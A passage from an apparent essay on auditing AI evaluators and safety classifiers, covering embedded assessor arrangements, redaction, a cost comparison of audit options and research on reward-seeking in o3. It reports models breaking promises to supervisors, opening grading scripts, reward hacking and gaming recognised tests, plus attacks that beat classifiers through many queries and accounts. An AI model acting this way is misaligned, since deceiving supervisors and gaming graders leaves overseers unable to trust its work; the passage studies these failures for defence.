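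*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Such access carries fewer risks than stronger forms, works on any kind of system, and shows how the system behaves in practice. Seeing that behavior is important when studying an evaluator. An auditor who had studied only KataGo's value head, for example, might have seen nothing wrong with the program. Auditors should therefore get the evaluator in addition to the working system, never as a substitute.

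Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, although examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't send them away, while METR is there by agreement. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators.

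*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is an early example of how redaction can limit what the public learns. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers get a more independent judgement than the company's own, but they can't check most of the reasoning. An audit of a safety classifier would face a similar problem, since the most convincing evidence of a weakness is often a working attack.

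OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to saved versions of the model and monitoring records.

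Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems but doesn't mention reward models or other graders by name, so it is unclear whether assessors will get to see them. One of Apollo's questions is whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their controls, which seems hard to answer without knowing what the graders rewarded.

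Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access to a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask for other redactions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce will say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to an employee's access.

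Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx has a good point about evaluators, because the engineers who maintain a reward model may already know of errors that an outsider would need weeks to find.

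The timing of an audit also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, partly because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. The case for early access is even stronger for critics and reward models, because they have their effect during training and the developer may not have kept the critic by release.

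Every additional auditor gives thieves another possible route. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If auditors work only on the developer's own machines, thieves have less to gain by attacking the auditors.

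### An expected-cost comparison

A developer can combine these considerations in a rough calculation, shown here with illustrative numbers. Suppose a private filter has one serious weakness, and a successful attack would cost $10 million.

- If the filter stays private and no outsider tests it, attackers have a 10 per cent chance of exploiting the weakness within a year.
- An audit costs $300,000 and halves that chance, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the weights leak. A leak triples the attackers' chance of success.
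- Publishing the weights also triples the attackers' original chance, to 30 per cent, but in half of those cases outside researchers report the weakness in time.

| Choice | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Cost of audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, no audit | 10% | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 |
| Private, with audit | 5.2% | $520,000 | $300,000 | $820,000 |
| Public | 15% | $1,500,000 | – | $1,500,000 |

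The audit is the best option here. This result doesn't depend much on the risk of a leak, which would have to reach 20 per cent before the audit stopped being worthwhile. It depends more on the cost of a successful attack, and the developer would do better to skip the audit if that cost were below $6.25 million.

Publishing the evaluator is better than using it privately without an audit only if researchers find its flaws before attackers do in more than two thirds of cases. Nobody seems to have measured that share for any safety classifier, so people who disagree about openness may be disagreeing about this number. The 10 per cent figure may also be wrong. If attackers can practise on a similar public filter, privacy protects the developer less than the table implies.

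The table counts only the developer's own losses. Other companies could use a published filter to protect their users. If that prevented more than $680,000 of harm a year, publishing would be the best choice for society, although the developer would still prefer the audit.

### The model under training

The evaluator's scores train the model, so they must influence it, but the developer can still control what else the model learns about the evaluator. This extra knowledge matters if the model has learned to work out what its grader wants and supply that, whatever anyone else wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this behavior *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

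Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developer's intent whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy's documents described a grader that favours one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two styles. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.

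Let $R_1$ be the share of programs in a given style when the grader prefers that style and users don't, and $R_2$ the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

If a model used the style in 80 per cent of programs in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, $\Delta$ would be 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.2. A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference when the grader and someone else disagree. The documents had to include such a disagreement because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may attribute them to users too.

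Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, it correctly identified which of the three a model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law about coding style. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three, while their preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but the evidence was mixed on two of the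 four main sets of tasks.

A second experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
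|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. Its behaviour changed most when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then became honest, even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. A developer could take some comfort from how easily the behaviour improved, but such honesty may last only as long as the model believes that someone is grading it for honesty.

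These versions of o3 were never products, and o3 is now an old model. The researchers also instilled the beliefs with about 20 million tokens of text, using a training recipe they had adjusted to make the model retain the new facts. But the effect also appears in other models. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

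Versions of o3 opened grading scripts or searched for information about the grader in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Keeping those files out of the model's working environment is an obvious precaution and takes little effort.

Controlling what a model learns from public text is harder. If a developer publishes a detailed account of what its grader rewards, future models may train on that account, much as these models trained on the fictional documents. A few web pages would have a far weaker effect than 20 million tokens, but the developer still cannot fully separate what it tells the public from what it tells the model. Publishing nothing would not eliminate reward-seeking either, because a model can infer a good deal about its grader from what earns reward.

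### What protective measures cost

A *withheld evaluator* is one the developer uses only to check results, never for training. It needs its own labels and training run. The evidence for it is good, because in the over-optimisation experiments the decline appeared only in the separate gold model's scores.

Each decision based on a withheld evaluator gives the policy a little information about that evaluator, so rare decisions reveal very little in total. Choosing the best of 50 saved versions conveys at most $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits, whereas training uses millions of scores. The bigger danger is that the withheld evaluator shares errors with the one used in training. Højmark and colleagues also show that some models recognise a test and adjust their answers to it, so a withheld evaluator should score ordinary work as well as special test questions.

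*Coarse outputs* are easy for the developer to implement, but they prevent customers from ranking messages precisely or feeding the scores into other software. An attacker needs more attempts when outputs are less detailed, as in the spam filter calculation. However, the UK AI Security Institute beat two companies' classifiers using only their verdicts.

*Query limits* are aimed at that kind of attack. Suppose the developer closes any account after 100 blocked requests, and an attacker needs 660,000 queries, as the institute did against Anthropic's system. If half of the queries are blocked, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. An ordinary user whose requests are blocked 0.05 per cent of the time could send about 200,000 before reaching the limit. A toxicologist would reach it much sooner and would need an exemption, which an attacker might also try to obtain. It is uncertain how well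 such limits work in practice, because the institute's accounts were exempt from bans.

Under *staged access*, a developer gives access first to its own testers, then to auditors, then to selected customers, adding each group only when the current one has stopped finding serious flaws. This takes staff time and delays the benefits of openness. The main argument for it is that the developer can stop at any stage before publication. There is little direct evidence so far. Transluce's pilot was due to begin in early December 2026, with a broader assessment planned for early 2027.

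*Retraining* has the most evidence for and against it. Adv-RM's repairs stopped its own attack but took far more computing than ordinary RLHF, and ARES made a language model safer but slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. KataGo's repairs worked against known adversaries but not against retrained ones. A developer who relies on retraining should therefore plan for testers to mount a new attack on every repaired version, with at least as much access as a real attacker could get.
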